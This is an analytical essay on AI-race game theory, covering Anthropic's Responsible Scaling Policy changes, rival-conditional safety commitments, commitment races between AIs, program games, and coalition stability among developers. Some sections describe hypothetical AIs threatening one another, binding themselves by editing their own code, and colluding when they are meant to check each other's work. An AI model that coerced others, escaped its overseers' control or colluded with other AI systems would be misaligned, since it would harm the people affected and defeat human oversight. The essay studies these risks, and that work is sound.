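In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

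The promise had an escape clause, though many readers took it to be unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the clause grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, extended it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so the policy amounted to a promise to hold back unless a rival raced. In that case, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

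The policy changed Anthropic's own conduct. In May 2025 the company activated stricter protections, mainly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, it built classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. But Anthropic found those protections manageable, so this case doesn't show whether it would accept falling far behind its rivals.

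On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's reason was a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

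That is a good argument against an unconditional promise, since it describes the developer that holds back alone and gets 0. It is a weaker argument for dropping a promise that already had an exception for careless rivals. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons as well:

- Tests often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong case that the risk was low without establishing that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before they finished.
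- The political climate in the United States had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.
- Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. The think tank RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a trained model from theft as "currently not possible".

Another problem, Williams and Freund note, is that a company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has a reason not to declare that it has.

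The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund report that others lost trust because Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They also regret the loss of a signal, since a pause by a leading company would have been credible evidence that it took the danger seriously. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause the same reaction as a pause if the company released the model anyway.

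Even so, they came to accept the new policy. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the escape clause, or dropped the promise and explained why. Using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to play down the extra risk from its models, so they prefer that it dropped the promise openly. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway.

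If sympathetic policy researchers thought that, rivals had little reason to plan around a pause either. Only concern for its reputation held Anthropic to the promise, and the company withdrew it before any rival had forced it to choose whether to keep it. The episode is therefore evidence that a company can't bind itself just by publishing a policy it can rewrite, but we can learn little from it about how rivals would respond to a binding promise.

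### What Anthropic now promises about its rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Three commitments in its Appendix A depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Under the policy, models cross that threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

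| Situation | Trigger | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Rivals are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
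| A rival has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better, and could copy it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No |

When Anthropic leads, it resembles the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can slow down for a while because its rival isn't yet setting the frontier. The commitment lapses as the rival catches up, which is when restraint starts to put the leader at a disadvantage.

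The commitment for careful rivals is a promise that takes effect only after all of them have supplied proof. If three competitors each had an independent 80% chance of being able to supply it, the chance that all three could would be only 51%. If every developer adopted this clause, they might all wait for someone else to go first.

Neither of the commitments to delay applies if a rival is close behind and its safeguards are poor or unknown, which is the situation most people have in mind when they talk about an AI race. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this is only a statement of intention.

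Anthropic itself judges whether a trigger has occurred. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, interprets the policy and approves the company's risk reports together with the chief executive. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors) must also approve the report. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but cannot declare that a commitment applies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement.

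The policy is also easy to amend. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so rivals may get no warning. It amended the policy four times between February and July 2026. Two of those amendments changed the definition of the automated-research threshold, which both commitments to delay depend on. In April, Anthropic (2026) specified that "doubling" meant the speed of overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. Both changes may be reasonable, since the threshold is hard to define. But the board can also cancel Appendix A, which makes it a weaker commitment than the bet in Schelling's example, which the buyer could not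 cancel.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what Anthropic wrote about the threshold in the filings for its stock market listing. On 2 November 2026, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had written that this model had probably not met the threshold.

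Outsiders reached other answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had received extensive private data from Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's unpublished figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but had seen only its public report, thought that it had been.

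Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to delay anything, because both commitments to delay also depend on evidence about competitors. After its announcement, the company was still "evaluating the implications". Its rivals can't easily check its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are understandable in a race, but a promise can't reassure rivals much if they can't tell whether it currently applies.

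OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had clauses about rivals in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and said that whether the company itself adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

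OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old one. Its default is restraint, and it responds to a visible event, a rival's release, so a careless rival is fairly easy to catch. It also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which should keep companies that share the clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to Anthropic's current approach but looser, with no stated trigger and no duty to delay. Under Appendix A, unlike either company's wording, a rival's good conduct can oblige Anthropic to do more.

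### The race to the top

Anthropic also hopes to influence its rivals by making good practice profitable, which requires no promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

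Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, recruits and customers worth 1.5 move from the developer that races to the one that holds back. Racing alone then gives a payoff of 3.5 instead of 5, and holding back alone gives 1.5 instead of 0. If both do the same thing, nobody moves, and the payoffs stay at 4 each for holding back and 2 each for racing. This is now an assurance game. Joint restraint can last because either developer would do worse by leaving it, but a developer whose rival races still does better by racing too. Holding back against a rival that always races would be the better choice only if the shift were worth more than 2.

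So the race to the top should spread undemanding practices more easily than demanding ones, and the record roughly fits. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and that some companies built similar classifiers against biological weapons. A White House accord also advocates outside evaluators of the kind Amodei pledged in September 2026. Even Anthropic dropped its much more demanding promise to pause.

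It is hard to know how much credit Anthropic's example deserves, because the Seoul summit and later laws in California, New York and the European Union also pushed companies to publish frameworks. Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own recollection. Anthropic can also set a bad example. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use its 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

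A developer gave up more on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the release of its latest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it while it improved the safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, and that Amodei meant it to nudge other companies towards calling for a larger halt. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones.

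Anthropic gives up revenue and some speed by delaying the release, so the delay is a stronger signal to rivals than a statement of support would be. But Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes, and delaying a release sacrifices much less than stopping development would. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Perhaps investors reward caution, which would help Amodei's argument, or they took the delay as a sign of how capable the model was.

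### Does leading also speed up the race?

Amodei admits that although the leading company can push others harder to raise their standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and so induces others to run both races. That is a poor trade if Anthropic's safety practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

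The trade is demanding. Suppose capabilities advance by 10 units a year and safety by 5, so the gap between them grows by 5. If a careful leader speeds up both by a fifth, they advance by 12 and 6, and the gap grows by 6. To keep the gap from growing faster, the leader has to add as many units to safety as to capabilities, which here means speeding up safety by twice the percentage.

Nobody has measured either effect, but there is little doubt that Anthropic is moving fast. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported an independent analysis that found the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic in a statement for racing towards AI that can build itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, alleged that the company's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while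 telling potential investors that such self-improvement is their competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report.

Amodei argues in Anthropic's defence that other developers would build powerful AI anyway, some of them in authoritarian states, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up, but says it doesn't always. This defence is a better reason for Anthropic to exist than for it to lead. Amodei writes that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If the loss of influence is small, Anthropic could drop back to a close second and keep most of the benefit while doing less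 to speed up the field.

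## What happens when everyone hurries to commit first?

A company can usually rewrite a published promise, as Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. A powerful AI system might bind itself much more tightly, by editing its own code or by building a successor that can only follow fixed instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma this would help, because a credible conditional promise leads both players to hold back. In chicken, the player that binds itself first wins, but if both bind themselves before either notices the other's commitment, they get the worst outcome.

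### Kokotajlo's argument

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that AI systems could get into commitment races with disastrous results. The argument has five steps:

1. Some powerful AIs may choose actions only for their expected consequences, with no regard for how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents consequentialists, in a narrow sense of the word.
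2. An agent like this gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would cost it more, even if the threat is plain bullying. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate.
3. The first agent to commit can therefore extract large concessions from the others.
4. This gives every such agent a reason to commit early, before it has thought hard about what to commit to.
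5. Agents that commit without knowing of each other's commitments can end up with incompatible demands and no way to back down.

An agent commits "first" here if it chooses before learning its rival's choice, even if the rival chose earlier in time. An agent can do this by refusing to look at its rival, so two agents that both refuse to look can both be first.

Kokotajlo illustrates the last step with two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose AI A and AI B are dividing ten units of computing power, and B can use only five. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.7 and B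 3.3, two-thirds of each one's maximum. If A has committed to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to 11.7 units, and each sees the other as the bully.

People also make threats but mostly avoid ruinous fights. Kokotajlo thinks AIs might do worse because they could commit just by changing their code, could prove more easily that they had done so, and might care less about reputation. He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and he wasn't certain the problem was big.

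### How often would two AIs collide?

Suppose an AI playing chicken must decide whether to commit to racing, without knowing whether its rival already has. If the rival hasn't, it will see the commitment and give way. If both AIs wait, assume that they hold back together. The AI's payoffs are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival has committed |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit unseen** | 4 | 0 |
| **Wait** | 3 | 1 |

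Let q be the probability that the rival has already committed. Committing gives an AI 4(1 − q) on average and waiting gives it 3(1 − q) + q, so committing is better as long as q is below 1/2. If each AI commits half the time, neither gains by changing its rate, and they collide by both committing a quarter of the time. Each gets 2 on average, though each would get 3 if both waited.

The assumption that two waiting AIs would hold back may be too generous. If they instead played chicken's random equilibrium, which is worth 2 to each, each would gain by committing until q reached 2/3. Their commitments would then collide four times in nine.

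This table has the same payoffs as chicken, with "commit" in place of "race". The power to commit moves the contest, rather than ending it, to an earlier time when the players know less and can't take back what they do.

A worse collision makes well-informed AIs more careful. If a collision were worth −10 instead of 0, committing would be worthwhile only if q were below 1/12, and the AIs would collide once in 144 times. But this depends on each AI guessing the other's q correctly. If each estimates the other's q at 5%, both commit and the collision is certain. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, describes such a case in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may bind their successors during that delay.

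The Center doubts that each AI would promise to drop its demand if the other turned out to have made an incompatible one. An AI known to back down invites high demands, so each may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

### Would capable AIs give in to early committers?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. In his example, one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If the proposer demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns the proposer slightly less than $5 on average. The proposer therefore gains nothing by demanding $6, however early it commits to doing so.

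The same policy works in chicken. An AI that gives way to a committed rival slightly less than three-quarters of the time holds the rival's average just below the 3 it could have had through joint restraint. Whenever the AI meets such a rival, this lowers its own average by about 0.25, from 1 to about 0.75.

Kokotajlo agrees that a truly rational agent would probably handle these cases well. But an agent that follows Yudkowsky's policy is no longer a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, since it sometimes refuses when giving in would get it a better outcome. Standard theories of rational choice recommend the best response to whatever the other side has done. Developers might build AIs that follow these theories, or AIs might learn to follow them in training. An AI could also make a binding commitment before it was wise enough to see why it shouldn't.

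That seems to me the stronger position on what early AIs might do, though Yudkowsky has shown that the problem isn't inevitable. Another weakness of his policy is that it deters only rivals that anticipate it. A rival that has already committed itself because it believes others will yield can't respond to the incentive. Yudkowsky has said that he was describing a property a solution should have, and that he couldn't derive the solution from first principles.

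In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued more confidently that artificial superintelligence (ASI) has no real need to hurry, because an AI can think for as long as it likes before it looks at its rival. Both AIs can then choose moderate demands and limit the damage if these overlap.

In the post's example, two AIs each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. They end up with 47% each, so a two-point overlap in their demands destroys six points of the pie. The damage grows quickly as the demands rise. Under the same rule, demands of 60% would leave each AI with 20%, and demands of two-thirds would leave both with nothing.

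The author soon found a possibly fatal flaw. An AI could gain by making an exception for any rival that had committed before it could know about the exception. Yielding to such a rival avoids a fight and seems to encourage nobody, because the rival didn't know that committing would work. But if AIs generally make this exception, those that commit blindly do best, so AIs again have a reason to hurry to commit first. The author had given the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later conceded that commitment races might remain a serious problem. The graded punishments might still stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

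### Programs that read each other

AIs might avoid some of these problems if they could inspect each other's commitments before acting. Ordinary promises between them may be worth little. As *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out, people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect.

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player gains by replacing its own. The simplest cooperative program holds back if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise races. If both players submit this program in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each gets 4. A player that submits a different program faces a racing opponent and gets at most 2.

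Programs that hold back only when their code matches are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that even an irrelevant comment in the code would make the two programs race. FairBot, a program described in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), instead holds back if it can prove that its opponent will hold back against it. Two FairBots hold back against each other even if they are written in different programming languages.

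This works because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, even though each program seems to be waiting for the other. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can prove X. Let X be "both programs hold back". If there were a proof of X, both programs would find it and hold back, which would make X true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove X, and both programs find that proof and hold back.

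In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used a computer to check results of this kind for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. They also gave programs partial information about each other and found that more transparency led to more cooperation. They see this partly as a danger, because AIs that should be checking each other's work could collude instead.

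Real AI systems are much harder to analyse than these programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% with nearly all meaningful names scrambled. Newer models may do better, but predicting what a short program does against one simple partner is much easier than establishing what a frontier AI will do in a crisis. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found that even when the rules are fully visible, some designs defect when one would expect them to cooperate, and vice versa.

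Letting programs read each other's code also doesn't settle who gives way in a game of chicken. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants that prefer different meeting times and must agree on one for the meeting to happen. If each player expects the other's program to yield to a stubborn one, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting never happens. The programs can read each other's code, but the players chose them before seeing which program they would face.

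### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol would give players time to discover a clash before it became permanent. They would make their commitments through a shared register, which might be a blockchain or an international body, under three main rules:

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, such as a minute.
2. Before the period ends, each player sends the register a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The decision stays secret until the deadline has passed.
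3. A player may make its decision depend on another player's only if its own deadline comes later.

Suppose one AI commits to racing, and a second does the same a moment later without having seen the first commitment. Both discover the clash while they can still withdraw. The first AI seals the decision "keep", and the second seals "withdraw if the other keeps its commitment". The first then races and gets a payoff of 4, while the second holds back and gets 1. Had both raced, each would have got 0.

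A fourth rule lets the first AI make its decision depend on a later offer. If the AIs can pay each other, the second might offer 1.5 in return for joint restraint. That would leave the first with 4.5 and the second with 1.5, so both would gain.

The protocol makes a collision less likely, but it still rewards whoever registers first. The second AI could also refuse to withdraw, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The greatest difficulty is probably adoption, because the protocol fails if players can make equally credible commitments somewhere else. The register would need a network effect to keep players using it. The number of adherents would therefore matter a great deal, even though the protocol is a rule about commitments.

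### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to reduce the damage if AIs make incompatible demands. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to a game that is certain to leave the players better off. More loosely, the change leaves no side worse off, however they would have played the original game. For example, two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war. They don't have to agree on a fair division.

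DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements out of renegotiation programs, which work as follows:

1. Each program contains a default strategy, with whatever demands its player would have made anyway.
2. The programs work out what would happen if the defaults met.
3. If the result would be wasteful, each program proposes outcomes that are at least as good for both sides.
4. If the proposals overlap, the programs carry out one of the shared outcomes. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

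Under certain assumptions, including that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate, each side is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off. In the chicken table, the efficient outcomes give a player 4, 3 or 1, so renegotiation would guarantee it at least 1, instead of the 0 it would get from a collision.

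But making collisions less harmful can make AIs more willing to risk them. If the settlement makes a collision worth 1 to each, committing pays 4(1 − q) + q, which is more than waiting pays whenever q is below 1. Both AIs therefore commit and get 1 each, when they averaged 2 before. The settlement leaves both worse off even though it makes every collision less harmful. To improve on the original average in this example, the settlement would have to make a collision worth more than 2 to each.

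The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects AIs to join a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more.

One way to meet that condition is to preserve the original game's incentives exactly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, do this with token games. Players first agree what they will really do for each combination of announced moves, then announce their moves. In one version, which uses an outside bettor, both AIs in the chicken table hold back, whatever they announced. Payments then give each AI the payoff it would have had if the announced moves had been real.

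| Announced moves | Payoffs before payments | Total paid to the bettor | Payoffs after payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| First races, second holds back | 3, 3 | 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both race | 3, 3 | 6 | 0, 0 |

The bettor buys the right to these payments before the AIs announce their moves. If each AI announces "race" half the time, the right is worth 6 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 = 2 on average. The AIs split that price, which adds 1 to each one's payoff in every case and raises its average from 2 to 3. Because the gain is the same whatever they announce, neither AI has a new reason to announce "race", and the real collision never happens.

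This solution is elegant, but it requires a binding agreement before play begins and payments that can match any loss. Few players could hand over something as valuable as what they would lose in a catastrophe. The bettor must also have no way to influence the players.

A simpler approach is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that it will make concessions to protect as readily as its original ones. A rival can then get the same concessions by threatening the surrogate goal, and carrying out that threat does less real damage. The Center worries that developers could rule this out by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval, which nobody could give if a war between AIs had killed the humans.

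### Can a large group remove the gain from moving first?

An early committer gains only if others yield. Suppose an AI that has committed to racing plays chicken with many others, one at a time, and a share r of them refuse to yield. It gets 4 when the other yields and 0 when they collide, so it averages 4(1 − r). Holding back with everyone would have given it 3, so committing is the worse choice once r is above 1/4. If a collision gave the committer −10 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to about 7%.

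Adherents matter here only if they refuse to give in. If a group includes 40% of the players and each member refuses 60% of the time, r is only 24%. If they refused 70% of the time, r would be 28% and committing early would no longer be worthwhile. Users and allies with nothing to withhold don't raise r. And if two leading AIs meet only once, supporters make no difference unless they can penalize the one that committed early, perhaps by cutting off its chips or electricity.

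To deter early committers, the members of the group would have to commit to several things themselves:

- They must race against an early committer even though giving way would pay them 1 and refusing pays 0.
- They must hold back with everyone who holds back, including each other. Otherwise, outsiders gain nothing from restraint.
- They need a shared test of what counts as an unacceptable commitment, or they may repeat the quarrel between Kokotajlo's two AIs.
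- They must make all this known before others bind themselves, since refusing can't deter an AI that has already committed.

The group therefore has to move early too. Its commitment is safer than an ordinary demand because it is conditional, and two groups that apply the same test will hold back with each other. But each member would prefer to let the others refuse, because every refusal lowers its own payoff by 1.

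*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a tournament that shows how a few refusers can protect many others. Glass wrote nine strategies in plain language. For each pair, a language model read both texts and decided whether the first strategy would share a prize of 60 with the second or keep it all. A strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first, while "always share" and "always take" came last.

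One of the nine, Chivalry, refused to share with any strategy that would take from an unconditional sharer. With Glass's payoffs, an exploiter loses about five times as much when one protector refuses to share with it as it gains by exploiting one unconditional sharer. A single protector can therefore make it unprofitable to exploit as many as five unconditional sharers. However, refusing is easier in this game than in chicken, because a protector that refuses keeps the whole prize.

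The tournament also included a strategy called Cooperation coalition, which punished exploiters and anyone who shared with them. Because this meant punishing unconditional sharers, Chivalry treated the coalition as an exploiter, and the two took from each other. A group that refuses to yield would likewise have to decide in advance whether to punish those who yield.

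## How large a coalition can hold together?

A group that refuses to yield to those who commit early works only while its members stay in it, and each member would rather let the others do the refusing. A pause in AI development has the same weakness. Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental treaties, because every country benefits from a safer climate whether or not it contributes, and no court can make a government join a treaty or stay in it.

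Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled what treaties can achieve under those conditions. A treaty is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing treaties can do little better than no treaty.

### Five developers and a stable three

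Suppose five developers are racing. Each one that holds back loses 1, but every developer, itself included, gains 0.4 from the reduced danger. None would hold back alone, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.4. If all five hold back, each gets 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.0, and if all five race, each gets 0.

Some of them could sign an agreement to do whatever is best for the signatories as a group. Two signatories would each get 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 by holding back, so they would race. Three would each get 0.2, so they would hold back.

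| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Does a signatory gain by leaving? | Does an outsider gain by joining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes, 0.2 instead of 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | No, it would get 0 | No, it would get 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Yes, 1.2 instead of 0.6 | No, it would get 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – | Yes, 1.6 instead of 1.0 | – |

Three is the only stable size other than zero, which is stable because a lone signatory would achieve nothing. If one of the three leaves, the other two no longer gain by holding back, so they race and the leaver loses its 0.2. A coalition of five is unstable because the remaining four still gain by holding back after one leaves. They continue to do so, and the leaver benefits without holding back itself.

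The five developers would get 5.0 in total if they all held back, compared with 3.0 when only three do. But the two outsiders would each drop from 1.2 to 1.0, so they would prefer the smaller agreement.

The example doesn't determine which two developers stay out, and each would rather be one of those two than sign. Joining is therefore a game of chicken. A developer that credibly commits to never signing leaves the others to form the agreement without it. But if three developers commit to this before learning of each other's commitments, there is no agreement, and all five get 0.

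Real treaties also let members decide how much to do. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett considers ten identical countries choosing how far to cut pollution. Acting alone, each cuts 40 units and gets a payoff of 3,800. If all ten cooperated fully, each would cut 400 and get 20,000. The stable treaty again has three members, which each cut 120 and get 4,600, while the seven outsiders each still cut 40 and get 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty achieves about 12% of the total gain from full cooperation.

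The limit of three depends on the costs and benefits. In Barrett's work, anywhere from none to all of the parties join, but large treaties hold only where cooperation adds little. If one developer's restraint were worth 0.22 to each of the five instead of 0.4, the agreement would be worthwhile only with all five in it. Nobody could leave without ending it, so all five would stay, but each would gain just 0.1. If restraint were worth 0.6, two signatories would be enough to make the agreement worthwhile, and the other three would stay out.

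So a long list of signatories may indicate that a treaty requires very little. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992, and Barrett asked whether they had merely agreed to do what they would have done anyway.

Stable membership doesn't guarantee compliance. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, point out that "self-enforcing" in this literature refers only to who joins and stays, and that most studies ignore whether members keep their promises.

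### Making it costly to stay out

A penalty on outsiders can enlarge the agreement. Once three developers hold back, another developer that joins them loses 0.6, because its own restraint takes away 1 and returns 0.4. If outsiders face a penalty above 0.6, the fourth and fifth developers join, and nobody gains by leaving. With a penalty of 0.7, for instance, a developer that left the full agreement would get 0.9 instead of 1.0.

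*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club of countries to reduce carbon emissions. Each member would keep its domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on a model of the world economy with 15 regions, and found that no region joined when there was no tariff.

In one example, the minimum carbon price is $25 a ton, the other rich countries have joined the club, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if the club had no tariff on nonmembers, but $44.1 billion a year better off if the tariff were 4%, because it would avoid the tariff and could charge it to others.

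Many sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, which gives each one a reason to stop. But in Nordhaus's model, a small tariff on imports benefits the country that charges it, as long as nobody retaliates. An AI agreement would more likely punish outsiders by refusing to sell them advanced chips. This costs the seller money, so chip-making members would always have a reason to cheat.

Nordhaus also found that setting the carbon price too high can keep countries out of a club. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff captured all of the potential gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region, and with medium tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. Most countries preferred paying the tariff to cutting their emissions that much, and because so few joined, the tariff applied to little of the nonmembers' trade.

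The same thing can happen among the five developers. Suppose each signatory imposes a penalty of 0.18 on every outsider. With three signatories, an outsider loses 0.54 and keeps 0.66, which is better than the 0.6 it would get by joining. With four, the last outsider loses 0.72 and keeps 0.88, which is worse than the 1.0 it would get by joining. The agreement can therefore settle at three or at five. A fourth developer stays out if it looks only one step ahead, but joins if it expects the fifth to follow, because it will then end up with 1.0 instead of 0.66.

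Members could also pay outsiders to join, but only if some of the members can't leave. In this example, all five developers together have 5.0 to share, but each could get 1.6 by leaving, which adds up to 8.0, so no division of the gains will keep them all. If three developers bind themselves permanently, they can pay the other two slightly more than 0.6 each for as long as those two hold back. The two recruits then end up with a little over 1.6 each, and the three core members with a little under 0.6 each, about three times what they had before. Everybody gains, although each would rather be a recruit than part of the core.

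Nordhaus is wary of such payments. If three regions agree to share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the terms, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. A majority can then overturn any new division in the same way.

### When joining gets easier as others join

In the example so far, a developer that holds back loses 1 whatever the others do. That may be wrong for an AI race, in which a developer that slows down loses ground only to rivals that are still racing. Suppose instead that it loses 0.3 for each rival that races. If all four rivals race, a developer that holds back loses 1.2 and gains only 0.4, so it races too. Once three of them hold back, it would lose 0.3 and gain 0.4, so it joins them. When all five hold back, a developer that leaves avoids no loss and gives up the gain of 0.4.

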